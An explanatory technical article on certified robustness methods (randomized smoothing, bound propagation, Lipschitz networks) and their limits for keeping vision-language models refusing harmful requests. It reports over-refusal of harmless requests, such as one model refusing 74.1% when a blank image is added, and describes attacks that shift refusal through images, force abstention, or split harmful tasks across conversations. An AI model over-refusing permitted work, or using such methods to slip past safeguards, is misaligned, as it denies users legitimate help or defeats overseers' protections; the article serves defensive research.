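# Certified robustness guarantees and the safety behavior of multimodal models

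## What is a robustness certificate, and what would one for safe behavior have to say?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's decision stays the same for every input in a defined set, usually all the inputs within some distance of a given one. Researchers developed certificates for image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. They did so in response to the discovery in 2013 that changes too small for a person to notice could turn a correct label into a wrong one. Many of today's large models also take images, but they return free text, and the chief worry is that an altered picture will get them to help with something they ought to decline. Whether a proof built for labels can rule that out depends on what the proof would be about, and to determine that, we need to know how such a model produces an answer.

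### From pixels to an answer

A vision-language model is a language model that can also take images as input. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides it into a visual encoder, which turns the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), a language model, and a fusion mechanism that lets the language model use those vectors. In Google's Gemma 3, for example, the encoder cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, computes a vector for each patch, and averages neighboring vectors until 256 remain (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). A learned projection then converts these 256 "visual tokens" to the language model's format, and they go into the prompt with the text tokens, which are words and word fragments. *LRCP* (2026) notes that most current models share this layout.

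The model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and starts again. If F^v stands for the visual tokens, F^t for the text tokens and y_j for the j-th token of the answer, the probability of a whole answer Y of length L is

$$p(Y \mid F^v, F^t) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid F^v, F^t, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

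This formula has no term for a decision to refuse. A refusal is a string of tokens like any other, and many different strings count as refusals. Every factor in the product depends on the image, so a change to the image can alter the answer at any token.

### What keeps the answer safe

Refusal training, one of several interventions developers use, changes the model itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes it as teaching the model to answer safe prompts in full and decline unsafe ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main technique for such fine-tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they rate highly. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to withstand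 them.

Other safeguards sit outside the model. A safety filter is a classifier that labels an input safe or unsafe before the main model answers. A judge is a model or rule that labels the finished answer harmful or harmless. Researchers also use judges to distinguish refusals from compliance. Judges make mistakes. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two judge models labeled 85,927 answers and agreed on whether the answer was a refusal in 95.3% of cases.

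Images need separate attention because an attacker can vary pixels almost continuously, whereas text changes only in whole tokens or characters. Developers also did most of the safety training on text, and *MSR-Align* (2025) reports that this training transfers poorly to models with vision. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) describes models giving harmful answers when a blank or irrelevant picture accompanies a prompt they would refuse as plain text.

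Studies disagree about how much the mere presence of an image affects refusal. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models and concluded that refusal depends primarily on the text of the request, since five of them refused more than 90% of directly harmful requests whatever the picture. Zhang and colleagues reject this conclusion. They attached a plain white canvas to 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. The canvas alone clearly changed how readily models refused in 17 of 22 model settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. The data conflict less than the conclusions, because the ten-model study also found that one model, Qwen3-VL-2B, refused more often with any image attached, and Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in that model. Blatantly harmful text seems to determine the response in many models, but a blank image can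 change it when the harm is less clear.

### Measuring a change

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a model go wrong. To prove anything about such changes, one must first say how large they may be. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use three distances to measure this, with pixel values running from 0 for black to 1 for white. For example, an attacker might change a gray image of four pixels from 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.2, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. The changes are 0, +0.3, −0.4 and 0.

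- The ℓ0 distance counts the pixels that differ. Here it is 2.
- The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel, here 0.4.

An ℓ0 limit lets an attacker change a few pixels by any amount, an ℓ∞ limit lets him change every pixel slightly, and an ℓ2 limit allows either large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 allows a change of 255 to one pixel, 80 to each of ten pixels, 25 to each of a hundred or 8 to each of a thousand. An 896 × 896 color image has about 2.4 million values, so the same distance spread evenly over them changes each by only about a sixth of a brightness step. Changing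 every value by 8 steps, which is still faint, gives an ℓ2 distance of nearly 49. An image radius, the largest ℓ2 distance by which an image may be altered while the certificate still holds, therefore means little without the image's size.

For text, the natural measure is a count, similar to ℓ0. The text budget d is the largest number of tokens or characters an attacker can change or add while the certificate still holds.

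None of these distances matches human perception perfectly, as Carlini and Wagner concede. Critics also call the distance-bounded attacker too weak, since real attackers respect no such limit, and too strong, since few of them can set every pixel at will. In *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) answer that nobody can formalize "looks the same to a person", and that robustness to small distances is a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. The reply is fair, but a model that meets this minimal requirement may still fail on any input outside the certified distance.

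### Surviving attacks and ruling them out

An empirical defense is one that has withstood the attacks people have tried on it so far. It can still fail against a new attack, as defensive distillation did. That method trains a second network to imitate the softened outputs of a first, and in early tests it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote three new attacks, one for each distance measure, and all three succeeded on 100% of the images. New attacks broke many other defenses too. Cohen and colleagues observe that, for a prediction from an empirically defended model, one can usually say at most that a specific attack failed to find a harmful change.

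Safeguards for large models have the same history. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a "cat and mouse" game in which developers patch the weaknesses that attackers find and attackers look for new ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that produced over 60,000 exploits against 19 production systems. It also credits developers with greatly increasing the effort an attack takes, though this improvement is not a guarantee.

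A certificate replaces the list of attacks with a statement about a set. In the definition that Mangal and colleagues use, a classifier F is locally robust at the input x, for a budget ε, if

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon: \quad F(x') = F(x).$$

A certificate covers every altered image in the permitted set, including those produced by attacks that nobody has invented yet. No one can check these images one by one, so *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) frames the proof as a search for the worst case, which is the smallest value anywhere in the set of the correct label's score minus a rival label's score. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 0.5 on the original picture, and a proof shows that no permitted change reduces the lead by more than 0.3. Then no permitted change can make the label "dog", and repeating the argument for each other rival label completes the certificate.

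Finding the exact worst case is NP-complete, which in practice makes it infeasible for networks of ordinary size. The usual alternative is to compute a provable lower bound on the margin. If the bound is above zero, the certificate holds. If it is not, either a successful attack exists or the bound was too loose, and the method does not show which, so an input that fails verification may still be robust. Attacks put an upper limit on the distance over which the network is robust, and certificates put a lower limit on it. If an attack succeeds at distance 0.7 and a certificate holds at 0.3, robustness ends somewhere between the two.

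The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that mathematical proofs of safety do not yet scale to large models, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls quantitative guarantees neither common nor practical for frontier systems. Both judgments concern strong assurances about how a system behaves. A robustness certificate is easier to obtain because it covers much less, only one decision at one input over one set of changes to that input.

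### The four parts of a certificate

To interpret a robustness certificate, a reader needs to know which system's decision it covers, which property stays fixed, which altered inputs the attacker may use (the perturbation set), and with what confidence the proof holds. Each of these is harder to specify when the decision is a refusal.

| Part | "The classifier still labels this image cat" | "The model still declines this request" |
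|---|---|---|
| Object | One classifier | The safety filter, the main model, or the main model together with a judge |
| Property | The output is one particular label | The answer, in whatever words, counts as a refusal |
| Perturbation set | Images close to the original | Altered images, altered prompts, or both at once |
| Confidence | Complete, or a stated level such as 99.9% | The same, less whatever errors the judge makes |

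It matters which component a certificate covers, because a proof about one component does not extend to the others. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify that a filter will keep labeling an input "unsafe". This is useful where the filter blocks what it flags, but it does not establish how the main model would respond to an input that got through. They also insist that the filter must judge image and text together, since a harmless picture and a harmless sentence can be harmful in combination.

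The property to certify is hard to define because a model's answers do not come from a short list. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) considers treating each distinct answer as its own label but rejects the idea, because the number of labels would be the vocabulary size raised to the power of the maximum answer length, or 10^500 for 100,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens. Something, such as a judge, has to sort the answers into a few groups before there is a decision to certify. For a harmful query, the paper's desired property is that a system that refuses it keeps refusing under any perturbation the attacker creates. Only a change from refusing to answering is dangerous. Any change from the correct label "cat" is an error, but a model that moves from answering a harmful request to refusing it has improved.

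Attackers of classifiers and chatbots face different constraints, which the perturbation set does not reflect. Someone who wants a classifier to mislabel a cat usually needs the picture to still look like a cat, and so keeps the change small. A chatbot user who wants forbidden help has nobody to deceive and may upload any picture. A certificate for one request with one image covers that request with nearly the same image. The white canvas of Zhang and colleagues falls outside it, because there is no ℓ2 distance between no image and a blank one.

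Confidence is the most straightforward of the four. A deterministic method never certifies an input whose output a permitted change could flip. A probabilistic method may do so with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. Li and colleagues stress that this probability comes from the method's own random sampling and does not depend on the input. An attacker therefore cannot increase it by choosing the input. Certificates for refusals are also subject to the judge's mistakes, which an attacker might well be able to provoke.

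### Refusal and harmlessness

A model refuses when it declines to do what a request asks. An answer is harmless if it does not help cause harm, whether or not the model refused. A model can comply without helping cause harm, and it can also refuse but still say something that helps cause harm.

A refusal can be wrong. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0% of the harmless requests when given text alone and 74.1% when the blank canvas was added. A certificate for one of those refusals would prove that the model makes the same mistake on every input within the certified distance. A model that refused everything would have perfect refusal certificates at every distance, so a count of certified refusals is of little use without the rate at which the same system refuses harmless requests.

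An apology does not make an answer safe either. Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3, a model with refusal training, for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge in two wordings. It refused when the wording sounded malicious but answered in full when the wording was neutral. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained differently, opened its reply to the neutral wording with "Sorry", withheld the figures, and gave general safety advice. The rest of that reply was harmless, but token-by-token generation does not guarantee that an answer will continue as it began, so a reply can also apologize and then supply the dangerous steps. A rule that checks for an apology in the first line would count both replies as refusals.

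Harmlessness is the better target, and developers have started to train for it directly. *ALTSTEER* (2026) attributes the shift to criticism that refusal-centered safety can be shallow and rest on surface behavior. Yuan and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety and use the product as the reward, so a seriously unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. A model trained this way often scores best by partly answering a doubtful request, and a certificate of refusal does not fit that behavior.

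Safe behavior is also harder to define. Whether an answer helps cause harm depends on its content, how much detail it gives, and sometimes what else the user has asked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user who breaks a harmful task into innocuous questions and asks them in separate conversations. Even if each answer had a valid certificate of harmlessness, the user would still get help with the harmful task.

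## How does randomized smoothing produce a certificate?

Randomized smoothing is the most widely used way to certify large networks because it doesn't require analyzing their internals. It runs a network on many copies of an input, each with its own random noise, and returns the most common output. If that output is common enough, a short calculation gives a distance within which no change to the input can change that result. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed the method as a provable defense. Cohen and colleagues then proved the largest distance that can be guaranteed from these outputs under Gaussian noise, improving on the smaller distances from earlier proofs.

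Call the original network the base model f. The smoothed model g returns the label that f gives most often on noisy copies of the image x:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr[f(x+z) = c], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here z adds a random number to each pixel value, drawn independently from a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, σ = 0.5 is heavy noise. A 224 × 224 color image has about 150,000 values, and this much noise typically moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 194, while certified distances are usually around 1. An attacker who moves the image a distance of about 1 hardly changes the collection of noisy copies or their vote.

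The certificate covers the smoothed model g, not the base model f. *Position* (2025) describes smoothing as recasting the model as a new classifier. The base model itself stays as fragile as before. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, note that modern image classifiers often have close to 0% accuracy when an attacker may alter the image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. At that distance, their smoothed classifier is provably right on 71% of test images. If a developer certifies the smoothed model but lets users query the base model, the certificate doesn't cover the answers those users get.

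### From votes to a radius

The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues has four steps.

1. Run the base model on a few noisy copies of the image, typically 100, and note the most common label, A.
2. Run it on a fresh and much larger set of n noisy copies, typically 10,000 or 100,000, and count the k copies that receive label A.
3. From k and n, compute a lower confidence bound on the clean smoothed probability p_A, which is how often the base model would return A over all possible noise.
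4. If the bound is above one half, return A with a certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

The second set of copies must be new because A may have led the first poll partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would overstate its lead. Developers can skip the first poll if they choose in advance which label to certify, such as "unsafe".

Nobody can compute p_A exactly, since that would take infinitely many copies. The usual lower bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the value of p at which k or more votes out of n would turn up with probability exactly α:

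$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = \alpha.$$

If the true p_A were lower than this bound, a count as high as k would be even rarer. The bound therefore exceeds the true p_A in at most a fraction α of runs, and most papers set α to 0.001. In practice, software computes the bound as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) gives this form.

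Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base model labels 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies "cat". The observed share is 0.99, and the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is 0.9865. The image radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.9865), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This gives 0.5 × 2.21, or 1.11. If the model had labeled 99 of only 100 copies "cat", the observed share would be the same, but the bound would drop to 0.911 and the radius to 0.67. With 5,100 "cat" votes out of 10,000, the bound is about 0.49, so the procedure abstains because the bound is below 0.5, even though "cat" received the most votes.

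Answering a user takes fewer votes than certifying an answer. Cohen and colleagues used 100 votes per image to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Each prediction took 0.15 seconds, and 65% were correct. The system abstained on 12% of the images, which fell to 1% with 10,000 votes. An attacker can exploit abstention, because an alteration slightly smaller than the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie and make the system abstain most of the time. A safety filter would have to treat an abstention as "unsafe" for the guarantee to be useful.

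### Why the radius holds

Suppose an attacker moves the image from x to x′, at distance ε. From the votes, we know only that the base model returns A on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. The proof derives the lowest share of A that any model with this property could have on the noisy copies of x′. The base model must return A on at least that share.

To construct the worst model, one must choose the region of image space where it returns A. The region has to contain a share p_A of the noise around x, and should contain as little as possible of the noise around x′. So one fills it with the points u that are least likely to arise from x′ compared with x, meaning those with the lowest ratio

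$$\gamma(u) = \frac{p(u \mid x')}{p(u \mid x)}.$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about statistical tests, establishes that no other choice of region does better. For Gaussian noise the ratio has a simple form. With δ = x′ − x,

$$\gamma(u) = \exp\!\left(\frac{\delta^{\top}(u-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far u lies from x in the direction of the attack. The points with the lowest ratios therefore form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For the half-space to hold a share p_A of the noise around x, its boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x, toward x′. The attack moves the center of the noise closer to that boundary by ε. On the noisy copies of x′, the probability of A is then at least

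$$p_{\text{adv}}(\epsilon) = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the cat example, an alteration of length 0.5 leaves at least 89% of the votes with "cat", and one of length 1.0 leaves at least 58%. If the system acts whenever the smoothed probability is above a decision threshold τ, solving p_adv(ε) > τ for ε gives the radius:

$$R = \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right).$$

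For a majority vote, τ is 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero, so the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With more than two labels, a label can win without a majority. For that case, Cohen and colleagues prove a radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the runner-up's probability. But their procedure uses the simpler formula, which never overstates this radius because p_B cannot exceed 1 − p_A.

Delattre and colleagues set a safety filter's threshold τ well below one half, so that the filter flags an input as unsafe even if only a minority of its noisy copies look unsafe. If the votes in the example had been for "unsafe", lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.1 would have increased the radius from 1.11 to 1.75. The same change reduces the radius for harmless inputs by the same amount, because the bound also limits how much an attack can raise a probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states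 that an attack of length ε can raise a smoothed probability p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ). A harmless picture that looks unsafe in 1% of its noisy copies would be certified to stay unflagged within a distance of 1.16 at τ = 0.5, but only 0.52 at τ = 0.1.

The proof works for any base model, including one that samples its answers, and doesn't require access to the model's weights. However, the noise has to be Gaussian for the boundary to be flat. Random changes to text tokens need a different calculation because their likelihood ratios take only discrete values, with ties.

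Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from the votes alone. For every alteration longer than R, there is some base model with the same vote shares whose smoothed version changes its answer. A particular model may still be much more robust than its certificate shows. In their example, a base model returns A everywhere except in a band around x. Its smoothed version returns A for every input, so no attack can succeed. Yet the band can be just wide enough to make the vote at x nearly even, which makes the certified radius nearly zero.

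### The ceiling set by sampling

Even a unanimous vote does not prove that p_A is 1. If all n votes agree, the equation for the Clopper–Pearson bound becomes pⁿ = α, so the lower bound is α^(1/n), and for a majority vote the radius cannot exceed

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

At α = 0.001, the largest certifiable radius is 1.50σ for 100 samples, 2.46σ for 1,000, 3.20σ for 10,000 and 3.81σ for 100,000. A radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ about 24 million. This limit applies even to a model that gives every image the same label. The limit is less sensitive to the permitted failure rate than to the number of samples. With 10,000 samples, reducing that rate from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the limit only from 3.20σ to 2.99σ.

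Each vote requires a full run of the base model. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 votes from a mid-sized network. A vision-language model that took one second per answer would need nearly three hours to produce 10,000 votes for one request. Seferis and colleagues argue, however, that far fewer votes can be enough, with little reduction in the certified radius.

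Lin and colleagues try to avoid most of these runs. They use one pass to approximate how noise would spread through the network, draw simulated votes from the approximation, and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to those votes. This lets small devices certify images up to 494 times faster. Lin and colleagues maintain that the formal guarantee survives, but the bound describes the simulated votes, which are only as reliable as the approximation. Ordinary smoothing doesn't have this weakness because it counts the real model's votes.

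### How much noise to add

The radius is proportional to σ, but more noise also hides the content of the image and lowers p_A. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measures this trade-off on ImageNet with 10,000 votes per image and reports certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

| Radius | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 | σ chosen for each image |
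|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4% | 56.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 52.4% | 37.4% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | 34.8% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 24.0% | 17.0% |

The drop from 34.8% to zero in the second column comes from sampling. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 votes, the largest radius that can be certified is 1.60, so no image can be certified at a radius of 2.0, however robust the model is.

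The last column shows Sun and colleagues' method. The proof assumes the same σ at x and x′, so it fails if an attacker can make the system switch to another noise level. They therefore choose σ with a second smoothed model, certify that choice as well, and report the smaller of the two radii. At radius 2.0 their method does better than σ = 0.5 but worse than σ = 1.0, and at every smaller radius it does slightly worse than σ = 0.5, even though they fine-tuned the classifier for this column and not for the other two.

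### Removing the noise before classification

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images because they were not trained on them. The theorem still holds, but p_A is so low that the certificates are small or absent. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base model on noisy images. Doing this for a large model that someone else has trained is expensive or impossible.

Salman and colleagues introduced an alternative called denoised smoothing in 2020. They put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an existing classifier and treated the pair as the base model. The same proof applies because it holds for any base model. Their denoisers were weak, though, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was only 33%.

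Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise and is therefore trained to remove Gaussian noise at many known levels. A diffusion model blends the picture and the noise in proportions √a and √(1 − a), so the level matching a given σ satisfies (1 − a)/a = σ². They found that removing all the noise in one pass works better than the usual series of small steps, probably because each small step adds new noise and loses some of the original picture. With a publicly available denoiser and classifier, and no retraining, they reached 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best.

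Denoisers also introduce errors. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, 2024) describes "hallucinated" images, in which the denoiser has added content that was not in the original. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) traces the distortion to the denoiser's estimate of the noise. The denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in that estimate, so heavier noise magnifies any error. The paper's method searches for noise that the denoiser handles badly and fine-tunes the classifier on the resulting images. None of these errors invalidates a certificate, because they result in lost votes and therefore smaller radii.

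### The best results on ImageNet

The highest recent figures come from diffusion-based denoising. In the table, only *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains a single network to denoise and classify in one pass. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Work | Test images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
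| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Lei and colleagues | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The rows differ in their base classifiers and test images, so small differences between them mean little. Hedayatnia and colleagues have the best number at every radius, but they tested only 100 images, so a figure of 74% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Their lead over Carlini and colleagues could easily be chance at radius 0.5, but probably isn't at radius 3.0, where they certify 29% against 13.1%.

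Lei and colleagues report beating the method of Carlini and colleagues at every radius, but they reran that method with a smaller classifier, and its original figures at radii 0.5 and 1.0 are higher than those of their own method. Their advantage in speed is clearer, since a basic version of their model certifies an image with 10,000 votes in 6 seconds, while the rerun takes almost four minutes. Later work has not displaced diffusion models. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) introduces a method that is 9 to 12 times faster than diffusion-based pipelines. In the paper's ImageNet comparison, it beats the other leading methods but not the diffusion-based ones.

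Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 has risen from 49% to above 70% since 2019. This radius is still small, equivalent to changing every value in a 224 × 224 color image by about a third of a brightness step.

### Image size and the ℓ∞ distance

Many attacks on images use an ℓ∞ limit instead. If an image has D values and an attacker changes all of them by r, the ℓ2 distance is r√D. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore covers every ℓ∞ attack up to

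$$r = \frac{R}{\sqrt{D}}$$

and none of the larger limits in full. A cleverer proof from the same votes would not help, because Cohen and colleagues showed that the set of alterations that Gaussian smoothing can rule out is exactly an ℓ2 ball.

The radius of 1.11 from the cat example corresponds to an ℓ∞ limit of 0.73 brightness steps on a 224 × 224 color image and 0.18 steps on an 896 × 896 one, Gemma 3's input size. Certifying 8 steps on the larger image requires an R of nearly 49. With 10,000 unanimous votes, that requires a σ of about 15, so the standard deviation of the noise would be about 15 times the range from black to white.

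These figures hold R fixed as the image grows, but Cohen and colleagues argue that R can grow too, because larger images can tolerate more noise before their subject becomes unrecognizable. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise, so the larger version can take four times the σ. R then grows in proportion to √D, and the ℓ∞ radius stays constant instead of shrinking. This works when the subject is still recognizable in the smaller image, but not for small print in a screenshot, which a vision-language model may have to read, because the averaging also blurs the letters.

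## Can interval bound propagation and related methods reach large multimodal models?

Bound propagation uses a network's weights to compute guaranteed upper and lower limits on each layer's values for a whole set of inputs at once, whereas smoothing needs only the network's outputs. If the limits on the final scores rule out a different decision, the decision is certified. The method is deterministic and covers the original network instead of a smoothed version, but it is difficult to scale. In 2026 the best verification tools handled an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but ordinary image-classifying transformers, the type of network in current vision-language models, were still difficult for them at under 80,000 parameters.

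### Intervals through a small network

The simplest version is interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces every number in the network with an interval. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx + b, and each input lies between a lower limit x̲ and an upper limit x̄. If W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, the limits on the output are

$$\underline{y} = W^{+}\underline{x} + W^{-}\overline{x} + b, \qquad \overline{y} = W^{+}\overline{x} + W^{-}\underline{x} + b.$$

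Between such layers, many networks apply a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. IBP applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval.

Take a filter with two layers that looks at two pixels, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 0.5. An attacker may change each by up to 0.1, so both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The first layer computes

$$a = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2), \qquad b = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2),$$

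and the second computes m = a − b − 0.5, the score for "unsafe" minus the score for "safe". On the original image, m is 0.5, so the filter flags it. IBP finds that a lies between 1.2 and 1.8 and b between 0.2 and 0.8. The lowest margin it can't exclude is 1.2 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.1, so it issues no certificate.

No permitted image has that margin. For a to be 1.2, x₁ must be 0.4, and for b to be 0.8, x₁ must be 0.6. The same pixel can't have both values, but the intervals don't reflect this. In the exact margin, x₁ cancels out, leaving 2x₂ − 0.5, which is never below 0.3. IBP's interval for the margin, from −0.1 to 1.1, is three times as wide as the true range.

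The error grows with depth because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured this in networks with 256 neurons per layer, using IBP for some of the intermediate bounds in an otherwise tighter method to save memory. The final bounds hardly changed in the 256×2 network, but they changed by up to 5.6 in the 256×4 network and by up to 792 in the 256×6 network. All the bounds were still valid, but one that is off by hundreds is useless for certifying a margin of ordinary size.

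### Linear relaxation

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of how each value depends on the input. It encloses every ReLU between two straight lines and then works backward from the output, substituting one layer's lines into the next, until it has a bound written in terms of the original pixels. If the number z going into a ReLU ranges from a negative value l to a positive value u, the lines are

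$$\lambda z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

In the example, neither ReLU receives a negative number, so no approximation is necessary and CROWN finds the exact minimum of 0.3. If the attacker may change each pixel by 0.2, the number going into b ranges from −0.1 to 1.1. The upper line is then 0.917(z + 0.1), and substituting it gives

$$m \ge 0.167x_1 + 1.917x_2 - 0.592.$$

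The right-hand side is smallest, at about 0.03, when both pixels are 0.3. That is enough for a certificate, although the true minimum is 0.1. IBP's lower bound is −0.7.

A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slope λ separately for each neuron to get the tightest result. It would make no difference here, since the proof uses only the upper line. The software library *auto_LiRPA* applies these methods automatically to most kinds of network, including transformers. Tighter limits take more computation. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks IBP as the fastest and loosest of the main methods, and α-CROWN as slower but the tightest of those that do not split the problem into cases.

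### Branch and bound

Splitting into cases can certify decisions that linear bounds alone cannot. With a limit of 0.24, CROWN's lower bound on the margin is −0.13, which is too low to certify the decision. If the input to b is negative, b is zero and the margin is at least 0.28. Otherwise, b equals 2x₁ − x₂ and the margin is at least 0.02. The margin is positive in both cases, so the decision is certified.

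| Largest change per pixel | IBP | CROWN | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | −0.70 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.24 | −0.94 | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The table gives each method's lower bound on the margin, and a positive bound is a certificate. Branch and bound is exact in this example, and given enough time it always finds either a proof or a successful attack. But each neuron whose input can be positive or negative may double the number of cases, so 100 such neurons could require checking 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

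The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, avoids most of these cases by splitting only where the bounds are too loose. It also processes thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor, so memory becomes the limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed 27 gigabytes to compute bounds for a batch of 2,048 inputs to a network with one very wide hidden layer, and dividing the work between two processors halved the memory needed on each. When they used branch and bound, the weights were no longer the main use of memory. Most of it went to the adjustable slopes, which the tool stores separately for each neuron.

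### Networks designed for verification

Developers can also use certified training to produce a network whose bounds are tight. It reduces the network's error on each example, as ordinary training does, and also reduces the largest error that the bounds allow over all permitted changes to that example.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a benchmark of such networks that the annual competition now includes. The images are small photographs (32 × 32 pixels in CIFAR-10 and 64 × 64 in TinyImageNet), and the limits apply to every pixel value. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image.

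| Images and limit | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Certified training produces much lower accuracy than ordinary training, which exceeds 95% on CIFAR-10. The second row also shows two networks whose robustness nobody can yet rank, because verification leaves some cases unresolved. The wider network has the lower certified accuracy, but it would reach 74.6% if all its unresolved cases turned out to be robust, while the narrower one would reach at most 72.6%.

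Another approach limits how sharply the network can respond to any change. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if

$$\|f(x') - f(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|x' - x\|_2$$

for every pair of inputs. If a classifier's full list of scores has a constant of 1, one label's lead over another can shrink by at most √2 times the distance moved, so a lead of 0.5 certifies an image radius of 0.35. This takes a single run of the network, where smoothing might take 10,000.

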